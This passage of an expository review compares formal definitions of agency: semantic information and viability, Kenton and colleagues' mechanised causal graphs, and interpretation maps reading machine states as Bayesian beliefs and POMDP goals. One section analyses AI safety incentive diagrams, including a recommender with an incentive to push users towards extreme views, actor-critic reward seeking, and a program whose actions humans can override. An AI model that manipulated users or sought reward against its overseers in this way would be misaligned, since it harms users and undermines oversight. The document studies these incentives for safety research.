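| Intact | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Confuses sites 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Confuses sites 3 and 4 | 1.5 | 3/4 | 3.31 |
| Fully scrambled | 0 | 3/8 | 7.20 |

In the last row, 0.95 bits come from uncertainty about whether the bird survives and 6.25 from the 5/8 chance of decay. The value of the bird's information is therefore 7.20 bits. Confusing sites 1 and 2 does no harm, but any further confusion does, so the stored semantic information is 1.5 bits and the efficiency is 0.75. Confusing sites 3 and 4 also leaves 1.5 bits but kills a quarter of the birds, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine survival.

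Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated a similar agent that starts in the middle of a row of five sites and has exact information about where the food is. It shares 2.32 bits with its environment, but only 1.37 bits are semantic because it can eat at once if the food is at any of the middle three sites. The value of its information is 22.1 bits. They also simulated an agent that moves away from where it believes the food is. This agent has the same 1.37 bits of semantic information, but their value is −13.7 bits because it would live longer without them.

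Measuring viability in bits also lets us compare the benefit of information with the work needed to acquire it. Acquiring one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work at room temperature, and the same work could instead lower the system's entropy by one bit. The bird's 2 bits of memory keep its entropy 7.20 bits lower than it would otherwise be. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the ratio of these two quantities, here 3.6, the thermodynamic multiplier.

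### Information gathered along the way

The bird has its information from the start, whereas a bacterium swimming towards food has to keep sensing. For such cases Kolchinsky and Wolpert use transfer entropy, the information about the environment that newly affects the system at each step:

T = Σ_t I(X_{t+1}; Y_t | X_t)

Each term in the transfer entropy is the quantity that Krakauer and colleagues call nC and associate with environmentally determined individuals. To find how much of the transfer entropy is semantic, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the system's response to its environment at every step, while leaving the environment's response to the system unchanged. Observed semantic information is the least transfer entropy that preserves viability. For example, the transfer entropy from the wind to a weathervane is high because the wind turns the vane, but none of it is semantic because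 a vane that turned at random would last just as long.

Scrambling is an intervention because the researcher changes the correlations from outside and then observes the consequences. Someone who only watched the birds might find that those with faded feathers live longer, when in fact they live longer because sunny forests hold more food. Moving birds between forests would show that the fading makes no difference. Baltieri therefore puts the theory in the causality-based family, even though it uses the same information measures as the informational individual.

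### Rocks, hurricanes and stones that fit their valleys

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest defining agency so that the more semantic information something has, the more it counts as an autonomous agent. If rocks were swapped between fields, about as many would crumble within a year as if they had been left in place. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm Caribbean sea would still be blowing an hour later. Rocks and hurricanes need almost no information to persist, whereas birds moved to strange forests could not find their food.

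Requiring semantic information answers one objection to defining agency by persistence. *A Matter of Time* points out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, so stability is too weak a test. Semantic information distinguishes the cell from the hurricane. It also excludes the undisturbed coin that scored 1 bit on Krakauer and colleagues' measures, and the thermostat, which would last just as long if its readings were unrelated to the room's temperature.

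But stored semantic information can also arise where nothing has learned anything. Suppose one kind of stone dissolves in rain and another cracks in frost, and erosion has left each kind only in the valley where it lasts. The kind of stone and the valley share 1 bit of information. Redistributing the stones at random would destroy half of them, so by the definition that bit is semantic. Observed semantic information is 0, because a stone's kind already reveals its valley and the valley adds nothing new. It is also 0 for the bird with an intact memory, for the same reason. To tell the bird from the stones, one would have to start measuring before the bird hid its food.

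### Simulated foragers and bacteria

The full calculation requires the probabilities of every joint state of system and environment, so researchers have since simplified it. In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) simulated a forager that burns fuel as it moves and dies when the fuel runs out. When food comes within a distance R, a sensor turns the forager towards it, and the forager eats whatever comes within a smaller distance r. They gave the sensor a random error of up to a fraction η of a half-turn either way, so each detection provides log₂(1/η) bits of information. They used expected lifetime as the viability function and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

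Lifetime hardly changed until the noise reached a threshold, and then it fell steeply. The threshold is

η_c = (1/π) arcsin(r/R)

The formula follows from geometry. The forager misses food at distance R, the edge of its sensor's range, if its heading is off by more than the angle whose sine is r/R. If r is half of R, that angle is 30 degrees, and the forager needs log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits per detection. The threshold was the same at different speeds and for four search strategies.

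At noise levels below the threshold, lifetime still fell very slightly, because a small error makes the forager travel a little further. Under the strict definition, which requires viability to stay exactly the same, every bit would be semantic. A usable measure therefore has to tolerate some loss of viability, and the amount of semantic information depends on how much loss it tolerates.

*Semantic Information in MC* (Brand, Wang and colleagues, 2024) models a bacterium on a 10-by-10 grid. The bacterium moves straight ahead unless it senses no food nearby or less than before, in which case it moves at random. It starves after 20 steps without food. The team scrambled its information by capping the number of nutrients it could sense, from 0 to 9, and measured how many bacteria were alive at step 200 over 20,000 runs. Allowing a 10% loss of viability, they found that a cap of three was enough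 when one nutrient appeared per step, and a cap of four when two or three did. When food is more plentiful, the bacterium reaches a low cap so often that it can no longer detect differences in the amount. Survival rose roughly in proportion to transfer entropy in the poorest environment but levelled off in richer ones. *Foundations of Future Communication Systems*, a 2026 workshop report, draws the lesson that the best survival does not require maximal mutual information.

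Each team tried only a few kinds of scrambling, so another kind might preserve survival with less information. The teams showed that one can estimate semantic information in a model, but they began with systems built to look for food, so they didn't test whether it would pick out agents that nobody had marked in advance.

In *Exo-Daisy World*, Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024) treated a whole biosphere as the agent. Black daisies warm their planet and white ones cool it, and viability is the share of the habitable land they cover. Coverage rose sharply at about 2.5 and 3.5 bits of mutual information between the daisies and their environment, then levelled off. But they left out the interventions because these would have taken too much computation. Daisies that have died out cannot vary with the temperature, so low viability may explain the lack of information instead of resulting from it.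 Sowinski and colleagues therefore do not claim to have found a strict semantic threshold.

In *The Physics of Life*, Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) describe laboratory tests that are still being planned. One would put self-copying molecules in a flow reactor under light that switches between weak green and strong orange, each favouring different molecules. If the mixture's composition preserves a trace of earlier conditions, this memory may raise production in proportion to the information that one period of light carries about the next.

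### Information used badly

LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, show why information should be measured alongside success. They built two controllers that must match one of two equally likely challenges. In both, the sensor passed on 0.53 bits, the memory 0.71 and the actuator 0.53, but one controller reversed its response. Over 100,000 trials each, one succeeded 78.8% of the time and the other 21.2%.

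They also proved that such a task requires some information. If the challenges are unpredictable and can affect the response only through the controller, a success rate of 78.8% requires at least 0.25 bits at every link. This supports the idea that a system that must respond differently to different threats needs information about them.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory can distinguish the two controllers if survival depends on the task, but only by the value of their semantic information. The amount would be the same for both, as it was for the agents that seek and avoid food. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open which measure should identify agents. A food-avoiding agent qualifies if the criterion is the amount of information, but not if the information must have positive value. The amount seems the better criterion, since an agent can be badly mistaken and still be an agent. By that criterion,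 though, a system's semantic information must affect its survival but need not improve it.

### Who chooses the goal

Researchers disagree about whether viability belongs to the system. Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, say it emerges from the system's own dynamics. The 2018 paper states that the scientist chooses the viability function from outside. The studies support the 2018 view, since they variously used entropy, lifetime, survival rate and ground cover to measure viability. The dynamics determine the value of each measure, but a researcher has to choose which one to use.

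Entropy also has drawbacks. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that a system can have low entropy and still be unlikely to be in a living state. They also note that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so the measure would not detect one turning into the other. They mention alternatives such as the probability of staying within a set of viable states, but nobody can specify that set for most organisms.

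Their main defence of survival as the goal is that almost any other goal requires it. This is true of most behaviour, but a Pacific salmon uses information about its home river to reach the place where it spawns and dies. Other researchers have replaced survival. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) allows a goal in its place, and *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) gives the extraction of free energy from the environment as one example of viability. Baltieri lists this flexibility as a strength and the lack of a settled goal as a limitation. If keeping a room at 20 degrees can count as viability, the thermostat has semantic information after all, and the observer chooses the goal, as in Orseau and colleagues' method.

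### Finding the system and the period

The theory also presupposes a division between system and environment, which Baltieri describes as assuming that we know the agent. Even the daisy model's four variables allow 14 divisions, and its makers chose the one that suited their view of the biosphere. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose searching for the division, period and initial distribution that give the most semantic information, so that agents would be identified automatically. But two birds in separate forests have 1.5 bits of semantic information each and 3 bits as a pair, and the value of their information doubles too. A search for the highest score would therefore select the pair over either bird, just as two coins score higher than one on Krakauer and colleagues' measures. Searching for the highest efficiency would not solve this, because efficiency is 0.75 in both cases. The division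 must also stay the same throughout the period, which makes the theory hard to apply to growing organisms.

The choice of period can change whether the information appears to have value. An hour after someone scrambles the birds' memories, none has starved, and the information appears to have no value. After a century, all the birds are dead whether or not they remembered where their food was, and the value is again 0. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a period between about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, and 100 years.

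## Agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had other effects

*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions affected the world in another way. The test is to change what a system's actions do and see whether it acts differently. Kolchinsky and Wolpert instead change what a system knows about its environment and see how well it survives.

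The idea comes from Dennett, who describes agents as moved by reasons. A firm sets a price because it expects that price to bring the most profit, so it would choose another if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size may block a pipe as well as any plug, but it is not an agent, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

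Orseau and colleagues' method has trouble with the rock because it considers only what a system actually does, and a rock blocking a pipe does exactly what a system with the goal of blocking it would do. Kenton and colleagues add that the method also fails for very simple choices. If a system chooses once between left and right, the description of its behaviour is already so short that no goal could shorten it. An experimenter could still find out whether the system would choose differently in other conditions.

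### Mechanised causal graphs

In an ordinary causal graph, each variable depends on its direct causes according to a fixed rule. A mechanised causal graph adds a variable for each of these rules. Kenton and colleagues call the ordinary variables "object-level" and the added ones "mechanisms". For example, if D is a mouse's move and X is the square where it ends up, the mechanism of X, written X̃, describes how slippery the floor is, and D̃ is the mouse's policy. Every mechanism has an arrow to the variable it governs and can also have arrows to other mechanisms.

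Many causal models assume that mechanisms never affect one another. This is reasonable for physical laws. Altitude, for example, affects temperature in the same way whether a country's towns lie high or low. But an agent changes its policy when the consequences of its actions change, so arrows into a policy are evidence of an agent. Kenton and colleagues therefore warn against using methods that assume independent mechanisms on data that agents help to generate.

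A thought experiment can distinguish the two kinds of variable. An experimenter repeatedly puts the mouse in the same maze, and the mouse can learn only from earlier trials. Moving the mouse to the left-hand square in one trial is an object-level intervention, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. Making the floor more slippery in every trial is an intervention on a mechanism. The experimenter then measures the mouse's policy after it has finished learning, which strictly requires infinitely many trials.

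A mouse that wants cheese responds to a slippery floor only because slipping affects its chance of getting cheese, so an arrow between mechanisms isn't enough to show what the mouse cares about. Kenton and colleagues therefore look for "terminal" arrows. To test an arrow from W̃ to Ṽ, the experimenter stops W from affecting anything else. If Ṽ still responds to W̃, W matters for its own sake. The experimenter also tries stopping V from affecting anything. If Ṽ no longer responds to W̃, Ṽ had been responding because of V's effects. An arrow that passes both tests is terminal, which makes V a decision and W a utility, the thing the decision is meant to improve.

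### From interventions to a labelled graph

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so it reaches the chosen square (X) only with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

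pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

The discovery algorithm applies the usual test for a causal arrow to every ordered pair of variables. It draws an arrow from W to V if, for some setting y of the other variables and some values w and w′ of W,

P(V | do(Y = y, W = w)) ≠ P(V | do(Y = y, W = w′))

Here "do" marks an intervention. The three object-level variables and their three mechanisms form 30 ordered pairs, 7 of which have an arrow. Two arrows run from D to X and from X to U, and one runs from each mechanism to its own variable. The other two run from X̃ and Ũ to the mouse's policy, since its best move changes when those mechanisms change.

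| p (no slip) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance after choosing left | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |

In the last row, the mouse chooses left because it will probably slip to the right. The size of the intervention matters too. If q fell only to 0.6, choosing right would still give the better chance (0.55), so the experimenter would see no response.

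The algorithm then looks for terminal arrows. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse cheese half the time wherever it ends up. Slipping no longer matters, so the mouse stops responding to p, and the arrow from X̃ is not terminal. U has no effects to cut off, so testing its arrow leaves the original setup unchanged, and the mouse still responds to q. If the experimenter instead makes the mouse's position random whatever it chooses, the mouse has no reason to respond to q. The arrow from Ũ is therefore terminal.

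A second algorithm turns these labels into a causal influence diagram, the kind of graph that game theorists use for decisions. D becomes a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable. This method doesn't require anyone to specify beforehand that the mouse wants cheese, whereas Orseau and colleagues' observer starts with a list of goals. But the algorithm can find a goal only if it is among the variables. If the mouse's real goal is to end its hunger and the graph leaves hunger out, the algorithm will label the cheese as the utility.

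Cutting off a decision's effects excludes things that respond for reasons unrelated to what their actions bring about. Suppose a toy mouse contains a magnet and the cheese contains iron. The toy turns towards the cheese, so its direction responds to q. But it would still turn towards the cheese if its direction had no effect on where it ended up, so the arrow is not terminal and the toy is not an agent. A living mouse might also keep running towards the cheese out of habit after its moves stopped affecting the outcome, and the algorithm would then fail to recognise it as an agent.

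### Assumptions behind the proof

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover the correct influence diagram under five assumptions, which rule out the habitual mouse.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's | The algorithm treats each connected group as one agent |
| Agents choose the best policy after every intervention on a mechanism | The algorithm would miss an agent that didn't respond |
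| Agents choose between equally good policies in a fixed order | A change of policy without any gain would look like a response without a reason |
| Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows | A physical process could otherwise look like a decision |
| Experimenters can make a variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way | They must be able to change which policy is best |

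The proof assumes a system made up of agents and chance variables, and shows that the algorithms label them correctly. It does not show that everything with an incoming terminal arrow is an agent in the ordinary sense. The assumption that only decisions have such arrows comes close to taking this for granted. Under weaker conditions, the algorithm still finds decisions but may also label other variables as decisions.

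A third algorithm translates an influence diagram back into a mechanised graph. It draws an arrow from a variable's mechanism to a policy if changing that mechanism could affect which policy is best. Translating an influence diagram into a mechanised graph and back returns the original diagram. Translating a mechanised graph into an influence diagram can lose information, because an influence diagram cannot represent an arrow into the mechanism of a variable that is not a decision.

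Two examples in *Discovering Agents* violate the assumption about separate groups. When a person and a robot share one utility, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. In the other example, an agent's decision affects its own utility only through another agent's policy, as a threat might, and the algorithm treats both the decision and the utility as chance variables. In both cases, Kenton and colleagues consider the mechanised graph correct but its translation into an influence diagram wrong, and they leave the correction to later work.

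### Corrections to earlier safety analyses

The method came out of AI safety research, which uses influence diagrams to work out what a system has an incentive to influence. One concern is that a content recommendation program may push users towards extreme views, because that makes their clicks easier to predict. *Agent Incentives*, a 2021 paper by Tom Everitt and others, proposed rewarding the program for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions. The influence diagram had no path from the user's changed opinions to the reward, so the program appeared to have no incentive to change them.

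Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the model comes from. If engineers train it on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model's predictions, and therefore the program's policy. The mechanised graph then has a path from the users' reactions to the policy that is missing from the influence diagram. The model in the 2021 paper was probably meant to be built another way, but the paper's diagram fits both methods. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an incentive analysis based on such a diagram can be trusted only if no arrows run into the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

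In 2019, Paul Christiano raised another puzzle about actor-critic systems, learning programs in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts the reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get a high prediction, and the critic tries to predict accurately. An analysis that treats only the critic as an agent implies that the system is not trying to influence the reward, although in practice it clearly is. The discovery algorithm finds two agents, so this single-agent analysis doesn't apply. *Discovering Agents* suggests that one can also model the whole system as a single agent that seeks reward, but doesn't prove that this simpler model is valid.

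The paper also corrects a diagram by Eric Langlois and Everitt of a program whose actions a human can override. They had drawn the program's policy as an ordinary variable, which made it look as though the program could see each override before acting. When the policy is drawn as a mechanism instead, the graph shows a program that learns how overrides generally work but doesn't see the present one.

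Kenton and colleagues arrive at all these corrections through thought experiments, working out how each part of a system would respond to an intervention. The corrections are evidence that the method can check diagrams of systems whose design is known, but weaker evidence that it could find agents in an unfamiliar system.

### Thermostats, designers and training

If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat. *Discovering Agents* therefore counts the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, reinforcement learning produces a different policy if the policy's actions have different effects, so the training process is an agent. The finished policy generally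 is not, because nothing changes it after training.

Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight about simple agents, which get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. The same reasoning applies to the rock if a plumber cut it to fit the pipe. The plumber would have cut a larger rock for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together pass the test. If a bacterium kept using its flagella the same way after they began to carry it away from food, the agent would be the bacterium together with the evolution that shaped it.

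Including the process also seems to admit cases that involve no designer or living thing. In the earlier example of two valleys, erosion has left each kind of stone only where it lasts. If rain and frost swapped their effects on the two kinds, each valley would end up with the other kind, and the erosion and the stones together would appear to have adapted. A reader commenting on the online summary of *Discovering Agents* objects that most people think of agents as physical objects and will find it strange to combine an object with its history. Other theories also disagree about whether history should matter at all.

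### Fixed policies that still learn

A capable system can fail the test if its policy is fixed. A chess program that had memorised a good reply to every position would keep making the same moves after someone changed the rules, whereas a program that read the rules before each game and worked out its moves from them would adapt.

But whether a policy is fixed depends partly on what one calls the policy. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues analyse a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines and learns from the payouts. They find a decision even though the program's code need never change, because they take the policy to be the choice of machine in a later round and leave the earlier rounds out of the graph. If the payouts change in every round, that choice changes too. If the policy were instead the whole code, which assigns a choice to every possible history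 of payouts, it would stay the same and there would be no agent.

Language models raise the same question, because they can adjust to a conversation even though their parameters stay fixed after training. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy et al., 2025) bases a definition of "functional agency" on Kenton's. The definition has three conditions, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree: generating actions towards an objective, representing how actions lead to outcomes, and adapting when that relationship changes.

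| System | How it adapts |
|---|---|
| Thermostat | Not at all |
| Language model | By using the context of the conversation |
| Robotic gripper | By updating its policy after success or failure |
| Human | By reflecting on a strategy and replacing it |

On this scale, a language model with fixed parameters can still have some functional agency. However, Miehling and colleagues also require the system to represent the outcomes of its actions, while the test in *Discovering Agents* only detects a change of policy. Neither definition requires a system to set its own goals, so both are weaker than the definition of Barandiaran and colleagues, which requires an agent to have a norm of its own.

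*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes a similar distinction between executing a policy and generating one. A program that compares a computer network's actual state with its desired state and applies a known correction is executing a policy its designers wrote. Other systems work out what to do while running. The paper describes a continuum from fixed procedures, through adjustable policies and planners, to systems that generate policies for situations nobody specified in advance. The memorising chess program would be near the fixed-procedure end of this continuum, and the program that reads the rules would be further along.

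### Which variables are mechanisms?

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that the paper never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw their example of a mouse and cheese as an ordinary causal graph or add mechanisms to it, but the paper's algorithm finds an agent only in the version with mechanisms. They also object that the algorithm is impractical to apply and gives a yes-or-no answer where Dennett's account suggests degrees. Their own measure, MEG, needs only an ordinary causal graph, though it covers only the conditions observed.

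The repeated trials in *Discovering Agents* provide a partial answer. A variable is a mechanism if an intervention on it lasts through all the trials and the system can learn about it. But this makes the distinction between mechanisms and object-level variables depend on how quickly a system learns. The reader who commented on the paper notes that people can change their whole policy after a single event, so that an object-level variable affects a mechanism directly.

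The same reader argues that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism, and the only evidence for it is the variable it governs, then it exists only in the modeller's imagination. Kenton and colleagues would leave such a mechanism out, because they require a clear procedure for measuring and setting every variable, including the mechanisms. This requirement answers the objection but limits where the definition can be applied, because experimenters cannot change the effects of many natural systems' actions.

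Even when an intervention is possible, its result may be hard to interpret. If a mouse keeps going right after someone has moved the cheese to the left, it may not want cheese, or it may not have noticed the move. Kenton and colleagues therefore require that an agent be aware of the change. Experimenters can tell a person about the change and let a mouse learn about it by trial and error, but it is unclear how they could inform an unfamiliar system that may not be an agent.

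The number of experiments also grows quickly with the number of variables. With ten object-level variables and ten mechanisms, each with only two settings, ruling out a single arrow could require testing the other 18 variables in 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. Kenton and colleagues mention that more efficient procedures exist. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a related difficulty, using the example of two mice that compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best policy depends on the other's, and the computation needed to find stable pairs of policies grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Mechanised graphs can represent this mutual dependence, but Kenton and colleagues assume that every graph has a unique solution, and many games have several.

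### Choosing the variables beforehand

Another example in *Discovering Agents* involves a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself and whether its reading is correct. If a modeller includes all three, the algorithm labels the blueprint a decision and the correctness of the reading a utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the algorithm labels the thermometer a decision, because people would have made a different one for a different temperature scale. If the modeller includes only the blueprint and the thermometer, the algorithm labels the thermometer a utility.

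Kenton and colleagues find all three answers reasonable and accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the chosen variables, which they call a frame. This is enough to settle whether somebody made a decision, but a decision label does not identify the agent. When the thermometer is labelled a decision, the agent is its designer, who does not appear in the graph. Orseau and colleagues' triangle would present the same problem if its experimenters chose its moves in response to where the balloons led.

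They advise including only variables that can be measured and changed, and whose values do not logically exclude one another. This prevents some mistakes but still leaves more than one possible frame, as Abel and colleagues would expect. In *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (2024), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues describe the algorithm as discovering agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions", a qualification missing from the 2022 abstract.

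### Groups as agents

Later work has used mechanised graphs for other purposes. For example, *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses them to represent taxes and early commitments in games. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) develops the definition most directly. It makes utility a function of the variables instead of a separate variable, and counts a policy as an agent's if it is the rational response to that utility in every situation.

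Complete indifference fits any behaviour, so under this definition alone everything is an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two situations. This excludes the rock in the pipe but not the magnetic toy. The toy's direction changes with the position of the cheese, and its behaviour is still rational if it is completely indifferent. Kenton's test of cutting off the decision excludes the toy as well.

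Jørgensen and colleagues then argue that several agents can count as one only if a simpler model with a single agent gives the same results as the detailed model under every intervention that both can represent. They prove that the actor-critic system meets this condition and that, at the simpler level, it is one agent that seeks reward. This proof supplies the argument missing from *Discovering Agents*. They also prove that parts whose policies never adapt cannot form a non-trivial agent at the simpler level, provided that every intervention in the simpler model has a counterpart among the parts and that the simpler model preserves all differences in what the supposed decision depends on.

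One test of the idea used five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as an agent with its own utility. For comparison, they also predicted no change in pollution.

| Voting system | Error when countries are agents | Error when predicting no change |
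|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, a system that charges voters for the cost their votes impose on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Countries with either of the first two systems respond to changed preferences much as a single agent would. The random system does worse than predicting no change, but some of its error comes from the lottery, since no single forecast can match an outcome that depends on which citizen is drawn.

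## Interpretation maps: when a system's states can be read as beliefs and goals

Virgo and colleagues ask whether an observer can read a system's internal states as beliefs about something outside the system. Their approach needs no experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues, but it assumes that the observer already knows how the system's internal state responds to every input.

A belief has to respond to evidence in the right way, so whether a system's states can be read as beliefs depends on how they change. If we considered only a stone's current state, we could just as well say that the stone believes it will rain tomorrow. Virgo and colleagues express the requirement that beliefs respond correctly to evidence as an equation, which can be used to check whether a proposed reading fits the system's dynamics.

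### Machines, models and the consistency condition

A machine here is a set of internal states with a rule, possibly random, for how each input changes the state. An interpretation adds a model of hidden states outside the machine and an interpretation map ψ, both of which exist only in the observer's description. The model gives the probability κ(h′, s | h) that hidden state h is followed by h′ and that the machine receives input s. The map ψ assigns to each machine state m a probability distribution over the hidden states, which is the machine's supposed belief.

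The map and the model together imply an expectation about the next step:

P(h′, s | m) = Σ_h ψ(h | m) κ(h′, s | h)

Summing this over h′ gives P(s | m), the probability of the input alone. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever input s can take the machine from state m to state m′,

P(h′, s | m) = P(s | m) ψ(h′ | m′)

Dividing both sides by P(s | m) gives Bayes' rule, so the belief assigned to the new state must be the old belief updated on the input. If P(s | m) is 0, both sides are 0 and any new belief satisfies the equation. Bayes' rule likewise does not specify what to believe after an event that was assigned probability 0.

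### A machine that counts heads minus tails

One of the examples in Virgo and colleagues is a machine that stores a single number, d, the number of heads it has received minus the number of tails. Suppose an observer reads it as deciding between two coins, one of which lands heads with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. The map is

ψ(heads-biased coin | d) = 1 / (1 + 2^−d)

At d = 3, the belief in the heads-biased coin is 8/9. If the next toss is a head, Bayes' rule requires

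(8/9 × 2/3) / (8/9 × 2/3 + 1/9 × 1/3) = 16/17

The machine moves to d = 4, and the map gives 1/(1 + 1/16) = 16/17, as Bayes' rule requires. A tail would have moved it to d = 2, giving a belief of 4/5, which also matches Bayes' rule. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the heads-biased coin and each tail halves them, so the correct belief depends only on the difference between the counts. The machine tracks this difference by adding or subtracting 1, so its state always corresponds to the correct belief.

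Other readings are also consistent. Virgo and colleagues use biases of 3/4 and 1/4, and an observer may suppose that the machine started out doubtful about the heads-biased coin.

| d | Biases 2/3 and 1/3, even start | Biases 3/4 and 1/4, even start | Biases 2/3 and 1/3, doubtful start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 9/10 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 8/9 | 27/28 | 2/3 |
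| 4 | 16/17 | 81/82 | 4/5 |

Every column obeys Bayes' rule at each step, and nothing in the machine's workings gives a reason to prefer one column over another. Virgo and colleagues allow that something outside the machine, such as its designer's intentions, might give one.

The observer cannot choose the biases freely, though. For two coins that can each land either way, the reading works only if the biases add up to 1. With biases of 0.8 and 0.4, for example, a head would double the odds and a tail would divide them by 3. A head followed by a tail should then leave the odds at two-thirds of their former value, but the machine returns to the same d and therefore to the same belief.

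A machine that stores both counts separately can be interpreted in more ways. An observer can treat it as estimating the bias of one coin, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. After 6 heads and 3 tails, its average estimate is 7/11. The observer can also use only the difference between the counts, which is 3, and assign the machine the two-coin belief of 8/9.

### Consistent but wrong beliefs

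The consistency condition depends on the machine and the observer's model, but not on the real source of the inputs. Suppose the counter's inputs are tosses of a fair coin, so neither hypothesis is true. The value of d will wander and eventually reach 10, where the belief in the heads-biased coin is 1,024/1,025. Later it will reach −10, with equal confidence in the other coin. The reading remains consistent throughout because the machine always updates correctly under the observer's model, even though that model is wrong.

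Friston's theory leaves less room for such mistakes because it derives a system's beliefs from its actual surroundings. Virgo and colleagues found a map of the right type in that theory, from internal states to probability distributions over external states. They could not establish whether this map satisfies a consistency condition, which would have to describe approximate rather than exact inference.

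A finite machine has only a trivial interpretation if it can move from any state to any other, whatever the input. Any state might then follow a given input, and each would have to carry the same updated belief, so all states would stand for one belief that no input can change. A finite machine can therefore have a non-trivial interpretation only if some transitions are impossible, however likely the possible ones are.

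The condition allows some randomness. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine with an undecided state, a state 1 and a state 2. From the undecided state, input 1 always leads to state 1 and input 2 to state 2. An observer reads states 1 and 2 as certainty that the hidden state is 1 or 2, respectively. If the machine then receives the opposite input, it may jump at random. The condition permits this jump because, on the observer's reading, the machine was certain that the input would not come.

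Still, the definition is very strict. If a memory chip has a one-in-a-billion chance of switching to any other content at each step, it has only trivial interpretations. A counter that stops at 100 also does not fit the two-coin interpretation, because once it reaches 100, another head should strengthen the belief but leaves the state unchanged. Virgo and colleagues expect a similar condition to exist for approximate inference, which most physical systems would need.

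*Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (2023) describes an interpretation map as a link between a physical machine and an ideal Bayesian reasoner, whose updates the machine has to reproduce exactly. One engineering example in the paper is a version of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. Each state of the filter specifies a normal distribution over what it tracks.

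### Adding goals

A machine with beliefs is not yet an agent, since it has no goals and takes no actions. Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo add both in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the true state is hidden. For example, a doctor may have to treat a disease without seeing it directly. Each treatment affects the disease, each test result gives a clue about it, and some outcomes are better than others. A POMDP assigns each combination of hidden state and action a reward that represents how good it is. The optimal policy π* maps each belief about the hidden state to the action with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards count for less.

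The system is now a Moore machine, which has inputs, internal states and outputs that depend only on the state. It solves a POMDP if its supposed beliefs follow Bayes' rule, allowing for the effects of its own actions, and if its output ω in every state m is optimal for the belief in that state:

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m))

A thermostat with two states can pass this test. Its states record whether the last reading was cold or warm, and it heats only in the cold state. An observer can read each state as certainty about the room's temperature and choose a POMDP in which the room is cold or warm at random at each step. The reward is 1 for heating a cold room or leaving a warm one alone, and 0 otherwise. Under this interpretation, the thermostat's beliefs update correctly and its actions are optimal. Heating never warms the room in this POMDP, but the interpretation is still valid because the model need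 not match reality.

A wrongly wired thermostat that heats only warm rooms also meets the definition. The observer can either reverse the rewards or keep them and interpret the thermostat as believing that warm rooms are cold. As Biehl and Virgo note, this definition ignores how a machine came about, unlike Kenton and colleagues' definition.

Their main example comes from a POMDP that Sondik solved in 1978, with two hidden states, two actions and two possible observations. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability that the hidden state is 1. The machine takes action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise.

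Suppose m is 0.25, so the machine takes action 2. According to the POMDP, this action leads to hidden state 1 with probability 0.5 from state 1 and 0.4 from state 2, which makes the new probability of state 1

0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.425

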